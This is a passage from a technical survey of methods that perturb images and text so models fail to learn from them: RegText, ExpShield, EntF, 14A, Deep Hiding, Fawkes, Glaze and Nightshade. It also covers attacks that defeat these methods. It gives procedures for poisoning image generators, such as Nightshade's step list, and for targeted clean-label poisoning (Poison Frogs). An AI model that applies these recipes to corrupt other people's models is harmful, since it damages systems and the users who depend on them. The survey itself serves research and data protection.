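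Java and colleagues argue that rare words have a larger effect on training, and support this with gradient measurements from a small sentiment classifier. Their mathematical argument is weaker, because in it the count of one word can grow faster than the total number of words. The words are also no longer rare once RegText has inserted them into most of the reviews. If the method works as a shortcut, the link between word and label probably matters more than rarity.

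The experiments used several language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on film reviews, news articles and a mixture of sentiment tasks. Fine-tuning on the protected data made the models less accurate than they were before, which is a stronger result than preventing improvement. However, the models date from 2024, and the task was to choose a label, which is only a small part of what people now train language models to do.

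Java and colleagues describe the inserted words as imperceptible, but one of their examples puts "mozilla" in the middle of a film review, where a reader would notice it. A trainer could probably also use a language model to delete words that do not fit.

In *ExpShield* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the owner of a web page inserts zero-width characters, or text that the page's style settings make invisible. Visitors see only the original text, but a crawler that copies the source code also collects the insertions. The method keeps every original character and limits how much the owner can add.

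Zhang and colleagues class ExpShield as a shortcut method, but its aim differs from that of the other methods. Liu, Hu and colleagues want it to prevent a model from memorising one particular text and reproducing it word for word, not to make the model worse in general. They hypothesise that memorisation depends mainly on a text's outlier tokens, such as an unusual name (tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model processes). ExpShield therefore places its insertions at these tokens first, and adds artificial outliers to draw memorisation away from the real text.

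To measure success for a single text, they compare how predictable the text is to two models, only one of which trained on it:

exploitation = ln( share without training / share with training )

Each share is the proportion of comparison texts that are at least as predictable to the model as the owner's text. If the share is 20% for the model not trained on the owner's text and 1% for the model trained on it, exploitation is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. A perfect defence gives zero or less. Comparing the two models matters because any language model can predict a common phrase, even one that wasn't in its training data.

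With ExpShield, exploitation was close to zero. Liu, Hu and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether a given text was in the training data. The attack's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, even when the model contained a backdoor designed to increase leakage. The models had between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

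The main defence targets a trainer who ignores crawler rules but makes little effort to clean the text. Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that removing every insertion without damaging normal text would take considerable work, and report that the method also withstands some active attempts at detection. The argument about removal is stronger for text hidden by style settings, since the trainer would have to work out what a browser displays. Zero-width characters are easy to delete automatically, although some languages, such as Persian, use them in ordinary writing.

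## Feature dissimilarity: moving data away from its own representation

Feature dissimilarity methods move an image's representation away from its original position. In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, the protector solves

max over δ of Σᵢ Dist( Φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), Φ(xᵢ) ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where Φ is a feature extractor, usually a trained network without its last layer, and Dist is a measure such as the Euclidean distance. The formula contains no labels, because each original image serves as its own reference point. This is useful to an owner who cannot predict how a trainer will label the pictures. A photograph of a dog might be filed under "dog" in one dataset and "animal" in another.

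Moving a representation further does not always raise the classification loss more. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using a representation of two numbers, and its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" equals the first number. A cat at (2, 0) has a loss of 0.13. Moving it to (2, 5), a distance of 5, leaves the first number at 2, so the loss stays at 0.13. Moving it to (−1, 0), a distance of only 3, makes the network classify it as a dog and raises the loss to 1.31. A protector who maximises distance would choose the first move, even though only the second raises the loss.

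Real networks have far more directions in which a representation can move without changing the prediction. ResNet-18's representation has 512 entries. With ten classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between ten scores, so at most nine directions affect them. A representation can move any distance along the other 503 without getting closer to a decision boundary.

The formula also doesn't specify which direction the representation should move. The representations of two cat pictures could move in opposite directions, and the noise would then not give the class a common pattern for a network to learn. This may be why none of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues put in this group uses the formula unchanged.

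### Entangled features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, set out to protect data from adversarial training even when the trainer's search radius is as large as the protector's budget. Their method, EntF, mixes up ("entangles") the representations of different classes. It measures distances from class centres instead of from the original image:

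μ_c = average of Φ(x) over all training images x of class c

EntF-push: max over δ of ‖ Φ(x + δ) − μ_y ‖

EntF-pull: min over δ of ‖ Φ(x + δ) − μ_z ‖, where z is the class with the nearest centre other than y

The push variant moves an image away from the centre of its own class, which spreads the class out until it overlaps neighbouring classes. The pull variant moves the image towards the centre of the nearest other class, which makes it a form of feature collision. Suppose the cat class is centred at (0, 0) and the nearest other class, dogs, at (4, 0). Pushing a cat at (1, 0) moves it towards the dogs, but pushing a cat at (−1, 0) moves it further from them. Pulling moves both cats towards the dogs. Both variants need labels, because the protector must know which images belong to a class to compute its centre.

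The code that Wen and colleagues released first trains a reference model adversarially, then uses it to compute the class centres, and finally perturbs the images with gradient code adapted from adversarial poisoning (AP). The example commands use a radius of 4/255 to train the reference model and a budget of 8/255 for the noise.

The protector has to train the reference model adversarially because of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Changing these features can move an ordinary network's representation a long way, but an adversarially trained network doesn't use them. A robust reference model's representation is harder to move, but any movement the protector achieves is more likely to affect features that the trainer's network uses.

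Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) had already shown, with a method called ADVIN, that noise can mislead adversarial training. Under attack, the resulting networks correctly classified over 90% of CIFAR-10 training images but less than 1% of test images. That result concerns robustness to attacks, whereas EntF lowers accuracy on clean images.

Wen and colleagues report that EntF lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points, about seven times as much as earlier methods, when the noise budget and the training radius were both 8/255. Discarding 83% of the 50,000 training images and training on the remaining 8,500 clean ones would have given the same accuracy. They also report that EntF works at larger training radii, on unseen architectures and when the protector perturbs only part of the data.

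This does not contradict the proof by Tao and colleagues, which helps a trainer only if the worst-case loss falls. That loss probably stays high if images from different classes have overlapping robust features.

### Does EntF work without adversarial training?

Wen and colleagues write that entangled features (EntF) make data less useful "no matter if AT is applied or not", where AT is adversarial training. But Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, call EntF ineffective against both standard training and adversarial training with a small radius. The table gives their clean test accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a noise budget of 8/255. Each column is an adversarial training radius, where 0 means standard training. SEM is the stable version of error-minimising noise.

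| Training data | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| AP | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |

EntF lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points under ordinary training and by 9 to 12 points under adversarial training at every radius. Its effect is no weaker at small radii than at large ones, and it only looks weaker there because other methods do much better. At 6/255 and above, AP and SEM have almost no effect, and EntF is the strongest of the three.

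For ordinary training, the disagreement is mostly about wording. A loss of 2.5 points means about 45% more mistakes on test images, which makes the data slightly less useful but is far too little to protect anyone's data. Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, ran EntF independently and got much the same result, with 91.50% accuracy after ordinary training compared with 94.59% on clean data. They also trained a network on a mixture of 80% EntF images and 20% clean ones, which reached 91.07%, while the same mixture with eight other kinds of noise gave between 84% and 88.5%. The network evidently learned a good deal from the EntF images.

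Wen and colleagues seem to have recognised the problem, because they also describe a hybrid attack meant to work on both ordinary and adversarially trained models. They would have little need for it if plain EntF already worked on both.

A likely explanation is that noise computed with a robust reference model leaves intact many non-robust features that an ordinary network can still learn from. If so, removing fine detail from the images should make EntF more effective. When Meng and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 images to JPEG quality 10 before ordinary training, the gap between clean and EntF data grew from 3 points to 11, as predicted. When they instead used a median filter, which smooths the image, the gap grew to 16. But with added random noise, the model trained on EntF images did slightly better than the one trained on clean images, which the explanation does not predict.

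The two later groups also measured a smaller effect under adversarial training than Wen and colleagues did. At a radius of 8/255, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for Zhu and colleagues and 8.3 for Meng and colleagues, compared with 13.3 for Wen and colleagues. Both later groups list the method only as "EntF", so the difference may come from the choice between push and pull or from the reference model. Even a 13.3-point drop would leave the trainer with a usable classifier.

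In practice, EntF alone protects very little, because the trainer can use ordinary training instead. The noise matters only if the trainer has another reason to use adversarial training, such as wanting a robust model or trying to undo a different kind of protection.

### 14A: moving away from concepts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One for All*, designed a method, 14A, that needs no labels. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that places pictures and short texts in the same vector space, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a dog". A second network, the generator G, takes an image together with its CLIP representation and outputs the perturbation:

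x′ = x + G( E_I(x), x )

Here E_I is CLIP's image encoder and E_T, below, is its text encoder. During the generator's training, 14A looks up the k texts closest to the perturbed image x′, which describe similar concepts s₁ to s_k, and the text furthest from it, which describes an opposite concept o. The generator then learns to lower

d( E_I(x′), E_T(o) ) − (λ/k) Σⱼ d( E_I(x′), E_T(sⱼ) )

where d is a distance based on cosine similarity and λ balances the two parts. Lowering this moves the image towards the opposite concept and away from the similar ones. Chen and colleagues chose k = 5 after trying values from 1 to 10, because it left the images least similar to the concepts they were supposed to leave.

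So 14A combines dissimilarity with a collision, although its target is a text that the method picks automatically. The opposite concept may make the noise consistent. Pictures of dogs probably have much the same opposite, so the generator would move them in similar directions even without a dog label. The concepts CLIP has learned would then serve the same purpose as labels in other methods. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the result as a shortcut.

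They trained the generator once, on ImageNet, and used it unchanged on five other datasets. To test what happens when the trainer's labels differ from the original ones, they also grouped each dataset's labels into 20 new classes by meaning. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18. Unlearnable Clusters is the earlier label-free method that uses cluster centres.

| Dataset | Original labels: unperturbed | Original labels: 14A | New labels: unperturbed | New labels: Unlearnable Clusters | New labels: 14A |
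|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 43.7 | 3.1 | 42.2 | 19.5 | 7.2 |
| Flowers | 84.5 | 15.2 | 75.7 | 62.3 | 29.6 |
| Cars | 40.4 | 6.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Food | 65.5 | 17.2 | 63.0 | 43.7 | 19.2 |
| Scenes | 50.4 | 16.0 | 56.1 | 41.6 | 28.7 |

Protection weakens when the labels change, but 14A still removes between 49% and 83% of the accuracy, depending on the dataset. The trained generator also needs only one pass per image, which is convenient for an owner who regularly has new pictures to protect.

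The accuracy on unperturbed data is low, especially for pets and cars, which suggests that these networks started from random parameters. Someone training on a small set of pet photographs would normally start from a pretrained network, which might resist the noise better. Chen and colleagues also did not test adversarial training. Since the noise stays within 8/255, the proof by Tao and colleagues applies to it, and nothing in 14A is designed to keep the worst-case loss high.

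### Deep Hiding: another picture inside the image

Deep Hiding, the method of Meng and colleagues, conceals a second picture inside each protected image. A photograph of a snake might contain a faint picture of a desk. An invertible neural network does the hiding. It splits both pictures into coarse and fine detail and mixes them through a chain of steps, each of which can run backwards. For the carrier image c and the hidden picture h, step i computes

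cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + φ(hᵢ₋₁)

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ · exp( α ρ(cᵢ) ) + η(cᵢ)

where φ, ρ and η are small networks and α is a constant. After the last step, the protector releases c and discards h. Running the steps backwards with random numbers in place of the discarded h should recover both pictures approximately.

The hiding network learns by minimising four losses together. The first penalises changes to the carrier beyond the budget, and the second penalises changes to its coarse detail, which people would notice more easily. The third requires the reverse process to recover the hidden picture, which forces the network to put real information into the carrier. The fourth, the concentration loss, makes perturbations within a class have similar representations, as computed by a pretrained ResNet-18. With the budget loss alone, the network hid almost nothing, and a classifier trained on the images reached 94.69%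 accuracy.

Meng and colleagues make the hidden pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using a different text prompt for each class and an outline that fixes the shape. The class-wise version hides the same picture in every image of a class. In the sample-wise version, the hidden pictures within a class share a prompt and an outline but differ in texture. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 10.08% accuracy with the class-wise version and 12.93% with the sample-wise one. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the figures were 2.42% and 2.70%, compared with 63.93% for clean data.

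Deep Hiding does not meet the definition of feature dissimilarity because none of its four losses maximises the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x). Hiding an image of a desk in an image of a snake may well move the snake image's representation, but the method neither measures nor optimises this change. The concentration loss reduces distances instead, by bringing the perturbations within a class closer together.

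Meng and colleagues' own tests suggest that the method works as a shortcut. They compared generated pictures with arbitrary ones, with the following clean accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Hidden pictures | Concentration loss | Class-wise | Sample-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | No | 21.82 | 94.38 |
| Arbitrary | Yes | 9.99 | 94.50 |
| Generated for each class | No | 10.55 | 10.58 |
| Generated for each class | Yes | 10.08 | 12.93 |

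Hiding the same arbitrary picture in every image of a class protects the data well, but hiding a different arbitrary picture in each image gives no protection, because the hidden content must predict the label. Deep Hiding therefore needs labels, or at least a grouping that matches the trainer's classes.

Meng and colleagues use the word "shortcut", and when they mapped which parts of an image a classifier relied on, they found that it used the hidden desk rather than the snake. Deep Hiding is therefore a shortcut in Yu's sense. It does not fit the narrower sense that Zhang and colleagues use, because the protector has to train a hiding network.

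The semantic content makes the pattern harder to remove. With a median filter, for example, accuracy was 15.58% for the class-wise version and 65.12% for AP. But the semantic content does not help against adversarial training at 8/255, where class-wise Deep Hiding left accuracy at 82.21%, only two points below clean data. When Meng and colleagues stopped clipping the perturbations to 8/255, accuracy fell to 10.00%, so the small budget was the obstacle, as the proof by Tao and colleagues would predict. Meng and colleagues argue that the unclipped images still look natural because the network puts larger changes where people are less likely to see them.

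### Dependence on the feature extractor

Each network computes its own representation of the data, so noise that moves the representation in the protector's network may not move it in the trainer's. The clearest evidence of this weakness comes from EntF, whose noise is generated with an adversarially trained reference model. That noise has a real effect on other adversarially trained models but hardly any on ordinary ones. Neither Zhu's nor Meng's group tested EntF with an ordinary reference model, which would have shown whether the pattern reverses.

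An architecture mismatch seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues built 14A entirely around CLIP, yet it greatly lowered accuracy on six networks of different designs, including a vision transformer. On the pets data with new labels, the transformer's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 8.6%. They did not try another encoder in place of CLIP, so it is unclear how much the result depends on CLIP's unusually broad training.

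How well 14A works depends more on the kind of image. Its generator expects pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so Chen and colleagues had to enlarge the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The noise still lowered accuracy considerably on both, but two older gradient-based methods protected these images better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the resizing, which loses detail that both CLIP and the generator need. 14A was also weaker on cars, where the same two methods did slightly better on ResNet-18 with the original labels. According to Chen and colleagues, ImageNet contains relatively few cars for the generator to learn from.

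Deep Hiding shows a large difference between architectures, but only in its sample-wise version. That version limited four convolutional networks to between 11% and 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a vision transformer reached 65.70%. With the class-wise version, the same transformer reached 9.99%. The transformer's higher accuracy with the sample-wise version could be due to the ResNet-18 in the concentration loss, or to the varying textures of the hidden pictures, since a transformer may be slower to learn what they have in common.

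## Feature collision: moving data towards another class, person or style

Maximising the distance from the original leaves open where a representation ends up. Feature collision methods settle this by choosing a destination. The protector picks a target T and solves

min over δ of Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(T) ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The picture still looks like x to a person, but the extractor Φ gives it a representation close to T's. The best-known protection tools, Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, all work this way. Their calculation comes from an attack with a different purpose.

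### Poison Frogs and the bending boundary

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to misclassify one particular test image that they could not alter. Suppose that the image is an aeroplane, t, and that the attacker wants the classifier to label it "frog". The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, b, and computes a poison image:

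p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the representation of x. The first term pulls f(x) towards the aeroplane's representation. The second keeps the pixels close to the frog picture b, so anyone labelling the image will still call it "frog". β sets the balance between the two terms. Each iteration takes a gradient step to lower the first term, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards b. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the attacker doesn't have to supply a wrong label.

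An example in which two numbers represent each image shows why the attack works. Typical frogs are at (0, 0), typical aeroplanes at (4, 0) and the target aeroplane at (3, 2). A classifier trained on clean data might label an image "aeroplane" if the first number is above 2, which is correct for the target. A poison frog is then added to the training data at (3, 2). To fit its label, training has to tilt the boundary, for example by subtracting the second number from the first and labelling results above 2 "aeroplane". Typical aeroplanes score 4 and typical frogs score 0, so the classifier still gets both right. The poison and the target both score 1, so both are labelled "frog", which is wrong for the target. The target was not in the training set, so this mistake does not raise the training loss.

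Shafahi and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final layer of a pretrained network, InceptionV3, to tell dogs from fish. One poison image among 1,801 training images caused the intended misclassification in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The attack succeeded every time partly because the final layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image including the poison.

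A single poison failed when all the layers were trainable. On CIFAR-10, the network adjusted its early layers so that the poison's representation moved back among the frogs, while the target aeroplane's stayed where it was. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons made from different pictures and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. In these trials, the target's representation moved into the wrong class along with the poisons, and the decision boundary hardly moved. Feature collision is therefore most reliable when the trainer uses a pretrained feature extractor without changing it.

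These clean-label attacks leave overall accuracy intact, which suits the attacker but is useless to a data owner. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) gives three further reasons why they could not protect a person's photographs. They cause an error on only one image chosen in advance, whereas a person who wants privacy needs the model to fail on every future photograph of them. They also rarely transfer to other models (about 30% of the time in earlier work, even between models trained on the same data), and a trainer can detect them as anomalies.

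Protective methods also use a different side effect of feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues wanted the target to take on the poison's label, whereas a protector usually does not care what happens to the target and wants the model to stop associating the original position in feature space with the owner.

### Fawkes: a face moved towards another person

Fawkes perturbs, or "cloaks", a user's photographs before the user posts them. Shan and colleagues start with feature dissimilarity as the ideal objective, but replace it with feature collision because having a target makes the search faster and prevents extreme representations that a trainer could easily spot.

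For a user called Alice, the method works as follows:

1. Draw some candidate people at random from a public collection of faces and compute the average representation of each person's photographs.
2. Choose the person whose average is furthest from Alice's photographs.
3. Pair each of Alice's photographs with a random photograph of that person, and perturb it until the two representations are close. The budget is a limit of 0.007 on DSSIM, a measure of visible structural difference.

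A face recognition model trained on these photographs attaches Alice's name to a region near the other person's face. The region around her real face has no photographs labelled "Alice", so the model gives a new photograph of her the name of whoever is closest. The other person does not need to be in the model, but someone in it must be closer to Alice's real face than her cloaked photographs are. Protection worked 68% of the time with only two people in the model and over 99% of the time with more than six.

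Fawkes gave complete protection when Alice and the trainer used the same extractor. With different extractors, the cloak sometimes barely moved the representation. Shan and colleagues therefore trained Alice's extractor adversarially, as Wen and colleagues later did for EntF. With this change, protection was at least 95% across four extractors. It was also 100% when the trainer built a model from scratch.

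They then tested three commercial services, using 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author for training and 32 uncloaked ones for testing. Cloaks made with an ordinary feature extractor gave full protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and none against Face++. Cloaks made with an adversarially trained extractor gave full protection against all three. The test covered only one person, so it can't show how much these results vary between faces.

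Amazon's service compares a new photograph with stored ones instead of training a classifier on them. Error-minimising noise (EM) protected poorly against such systems. Fawkes could do better, because its cloak changes a stored photograph's representation whether or not anyone trains on the photograph. Here, a cloaked photograph is much like a test-time adversarial example placed in the trainer's database, so its protection depends heavily on which extractor computes the representation.

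The user also has to cloak nearly all their photographs, as protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of those in the training set were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggest opening a second account with pictures of someone else, perturbed so that their features move towards those of the user's real face. The model can then learn to associate those features with another name, which is close to the original use of Poison Frogs. With such an account, and if the user knew the trainer's feature extractor, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked. When the researchers optimised the second account's pictures for four possible extractors at once, protection stayed above 65%.

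### Glaze: an artwork moved towards a restyled copy

Image generators can imitate an artist after fine-tuning on about 20 pictures. The same research group at the University of Chicago first tried to prevent this with Fawkes, but it worked poorly even when the cloaks were clearly visible. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) explain that a face recognition network mainly represents identity, while an image generator must be able to reconstruct the whole picture. Its representation therefore includes objects, positions, colours and style together, and a general cloak uses most of its budget on features unrelated to style.

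Glaze gets around this by choosing a target that differs from the original mostly in style. It first uses an existing image model to redraw the artist's picture x in another style T, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh, keeping the subject and composition. With Ω(x, T) for the redrawn copy, it then solves

min over δ of Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), with the visible change below p

The two pictures have much the same content, so the easiest way to bring their representations together is to change the features connected with style. Glaze measures the visible change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people, and sets p to 0.05. It picks the target style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance from the artist's own. The extractor is normally the image encoder of Stable Diffusion, the model most imitators were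 using at the time.

A model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures associates the artist's name with the target style or with a mixture of that style and the artist's own. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift is useful, because a generator's output changes gradually with its representation and an incoherent mixture of styles is useless to an imitator.

Artists compared four original pictures with four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked. They judged it successful in over 93% of cases with Glaze, and in under 5% without it. The rate was above 90% when the imitator used a different extractor, and 87.2% when only a quarter of the artist's pictures carried a cloak. Glaze therefore tolerates unprotected pictures much better than Fawkes does. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. A recognition system only has to get the name right, but an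 imitation has to look convincing, and the artists counted poor picture quality as successful protection.

In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% were willing to post pictures with this level of perturbation. About a third would accept a level of 0.2, which is plainly visible.

### Nightshade: one prompt moved towards another

Glaze protects an artist against someone who fine-tunes a model on that artist's work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the large base model, so that a prompt such as "dog" would produce cats for every user. This can work even though these models train on hundreds of millions of pictures, because only a small share of those pictures relate to any one prompt. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns in the captions each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images.

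To attack "dog", Nightshade:

1. collects captioned pictures of dogs, and selects those whose captions are closest in meaning to the word "dog";
2. asks an open image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times, to get typical cats as targets;
3. perturbs each dog picture so that its representation approaches that of one of the generated cats, with an LPIPS limit of 0.07.

The caption still matches the visible picture, so a person sees nothing wrong. During training, however, the model receives the word "dog" together with the features of a cat. Using generated targets makes these features consistent, so the Nightshade pictures all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary a lot, and their effects on the model partly cancel out.

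The consistency seems to matter more than the collision. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's perturbations for this purpose, they needed about 800 pictures, hardly better than captioning cat pictures "dog". Nightshade needed about 100. Nightshade also worked when the attacker and trainer used different models, succeeding 72% to 90% of the time with 200 pictures.

The figure of 100 depends on how much clean data the trainer uses. In three of the four tests, the trainer updated an existing model with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 perturbed ones made up about 0.1% of the update. In the fourth, the trainer built a model from scratch using a million pictures, with about 2,260 clean pictures related to each prompt. The number of perturbed pictures needed for that model grew in proportion to the number of related clean ones and averaged 2% of it. Large pretraining collections contained about 986,000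 related pictures per tested prompt. If the same proportion held at that scale, an attack on a model trained from scratch would need nearly 20,000 perturbed pictures, too many for one artist but perhaps not for a film studio or a large group.

The damage spreads to related prompts, so it is harder to avoid by rewording the prompt. The table gives the percentage of generated images that a classifier judged not to show the requested concept. Distance is measured in the model's representation of text.

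| Distance from the attacked prompt | Average number of prompts | With 100 perturbed pictures | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prompt itself) | 1 | 85 | 97 |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 96 |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 88 |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 55 |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 6 |

The figures in the last row are no worse than for an undamaged model, which also fails on up to 8% of images. Attacking many prompts at once, however, affects all of the model's output. With 250 prompts attacked, using 100 pictures each, the FID of Stable Diffusion XL rose from 15.0 to 39.6, while random noise scores 49.4. The attack used 25,000 perturbed pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pictures in the update.

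Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent, meant to make ignoring an owner's wishes more expensive than paying for a licence. It does not stop a model from learning a particular artist's style. Shan and colleagues also argue that detection would suit the owner, because a trainer who filters out Nightshade pictures no longer trains on them. In their tests, discarding pictures with unusually high loss, or with captions that seemed not to match, caught fewer than half of the perturbed pictures and lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 5 points.

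### Unlearnable Clusters: a borderline case

The method described in *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) computes representations with a surrogate and divides the images into ten clusters of similar pictures, without using labels. A generator network then produces one perturbation for each cluster, trained to minimise

the sum over images x in cluster i of d( Φ(x + δᵢ), centre of cluster i + 1 )

The last cluster moves towards the first. The method's formula contains no classification loss, so it fits better here than among the error-minimising methods, where Zhang and colleagues list it. EntF-pull uses class centres in the same way. One taxonomy also lists MI-UE, which is based on mutual information, as a feature-collision method.

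The purpose was to protect data whose eventual labels the owner cannot predict. In the tests, the protector did not have the trainer's labels, so the earlier methods had to use labels predicted by an ImageNet model. The table shows clean test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size.

| Training data | Pets | Cars | Food | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
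| Unperturbed | 62.31 | 67.18 | 78.97 | 77.76 |
| EM | 52.96 | 54.43 | 75.47 | 74.20 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 50.86 | 51.91 | 75.07 | 73.76 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, ResNet-50 surrogate | 12.21 | 33.57 | 55.29 | 54.80 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, CLIP surrogate | 4.69 | 4.74 | 19.07 | 39.78 |

CLIP is probably the better surrogate because it learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so its clusters depend less on one fixed set of classes. The method also worked on two commercial training platforms. On the cars data, its best version reduced accuracy from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu's PaddlePaddle.

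The trained network seems to learn something more like a shortcut. On the pets data, it fitted the perturbed training images perfectly, but its accuracy on clean test images barely improved. When the test images also carried the noise, accuracy rose above 60%, about what a normally trained network achieves on clean images. So the network had learned to recognise the perturbation. This is unsurprising, because every image in a cluster carries the same perturbation, and clusters of similar pictures overlap with most sensible sets of labels. Fawkes and Glaze compute a separate perturbation for each picture, so their design includes no such shared pattern.

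### A cloak cannot be updated after release

A collision happens in a particular representation, and the trainer can switch to another one. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, using photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person cloaked all of their training photographs, and the system identified the person in a new photograph by finding the stored photograph with the closest representation.

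A trainer can simply wait, keeping old photographs and applying each new extractor to them as it appears. The first public version of Fawkes, from July 2020, had a substantial effect only on the extractor it was optimised against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its own surrogate and transferred to several older extractors, but it failed against MagFace, an extractor published a month before its release. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned on faces.

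Fawkes did much worse in these tests than in its makers' own. The makers mostly tested it against trained classifiers and used adversarially trained extractors to improve transfer, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly tested the released software against nearest-match systems. Nearest matching may also explain why they found that a single uncloaked photograph could break the protection. Such a system can identify Alice if a new picture of her is close to one of her stored pictures, even if the others are far away.

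A trainer who does not want to wait can use the protection tool itself, which has to be public for people to use it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of half the celebrities, then fine-tuned an extractor on the clean and cloaked versions together, with the correct names. Before the fine-tuning, the system misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, cloaked users were no better protected than other users. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because a published cloak never changes. The researchers also trained a detector that identified cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

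Fawkes's makers could release better versions, but these would not protect photographs that a trainer has already collected. When half of a person's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate on version 1.0's own surrogate was only 6%, because the old half no longer protected anything. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race and that legislation is people's only hope. Shan and colleagues had already accepted in the original paper that Fawkes was not future-proof, and called it a first step towards longer-term protection.

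The group gave a fuller answer in the Glaze paper, where they tried the same kind of robust fine-tuning on an image generator. Artists still rated the protection as successful in over 88% of cases, and robust training also made the pictures worse. Shan and colleagues argue that when robust training removes most of a cloak's effect, a classifier usually identifies the person correctly again, but in a generator any remaining shift still shows in the picture. This distinction is reasonable, but it only applies to countermeasures that leave some of the cloak in place.

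### Cleaning the pictures before training

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, removed the cloak before training instead of making the model resistant to it. They tested Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, which, like Glaze, acts on the generator's image encoder. They first noticed that Glaze protected much less well than its makers had reported, even when no one tried to defeat it. The cause was small differences in the fine-tuning program, a standard one that anyone could download.

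They then tried four ways of treating the pictures. The simplest was to add a little random noise. The second, DiffPure, uses an image generator to redraw the picture slightly. The third, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise and then runs a program that enlarges pictures. That program was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the cloak as it enlarges them. The fourth, IMPRESS++, is more complicated and needs access to the model's internals.

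For each of ten artists, Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures. Online workers compared the results with imitations made from unprotected pictures, judging style and quality separately. The researchers conclude that an imitator can easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations from protected art were as good as those from unprotected art.

The Glaze paper had also tested noise and image enlargement, and found that protection stayed above 85%. The order of the steps probably explains much of the disagreement. In the Glaze tests, the model trained on noisy or compressed pictures, and the researchers cleaned up its output only after it had learned from the cloaked pictures. Hönig and colleagues cleaned the pictures before training. They also found that enlarging a JPEG-compressed picture magnifies the compression marks, so they used noise instead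 of compression.

The studies also used different judges. Glaze's makers relied on artists, who might notice faults that online workers miss. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. They argue that the opinions of ordinary people matter because they buy art.

Hönig and colleagues also tested updates of Glaze and Mist released after their main study ended, and found them about as easy to defeat as the versions they had tested first. After they disclosed their results, Glaze's makers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study.

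### Learning to subtract the perturbation

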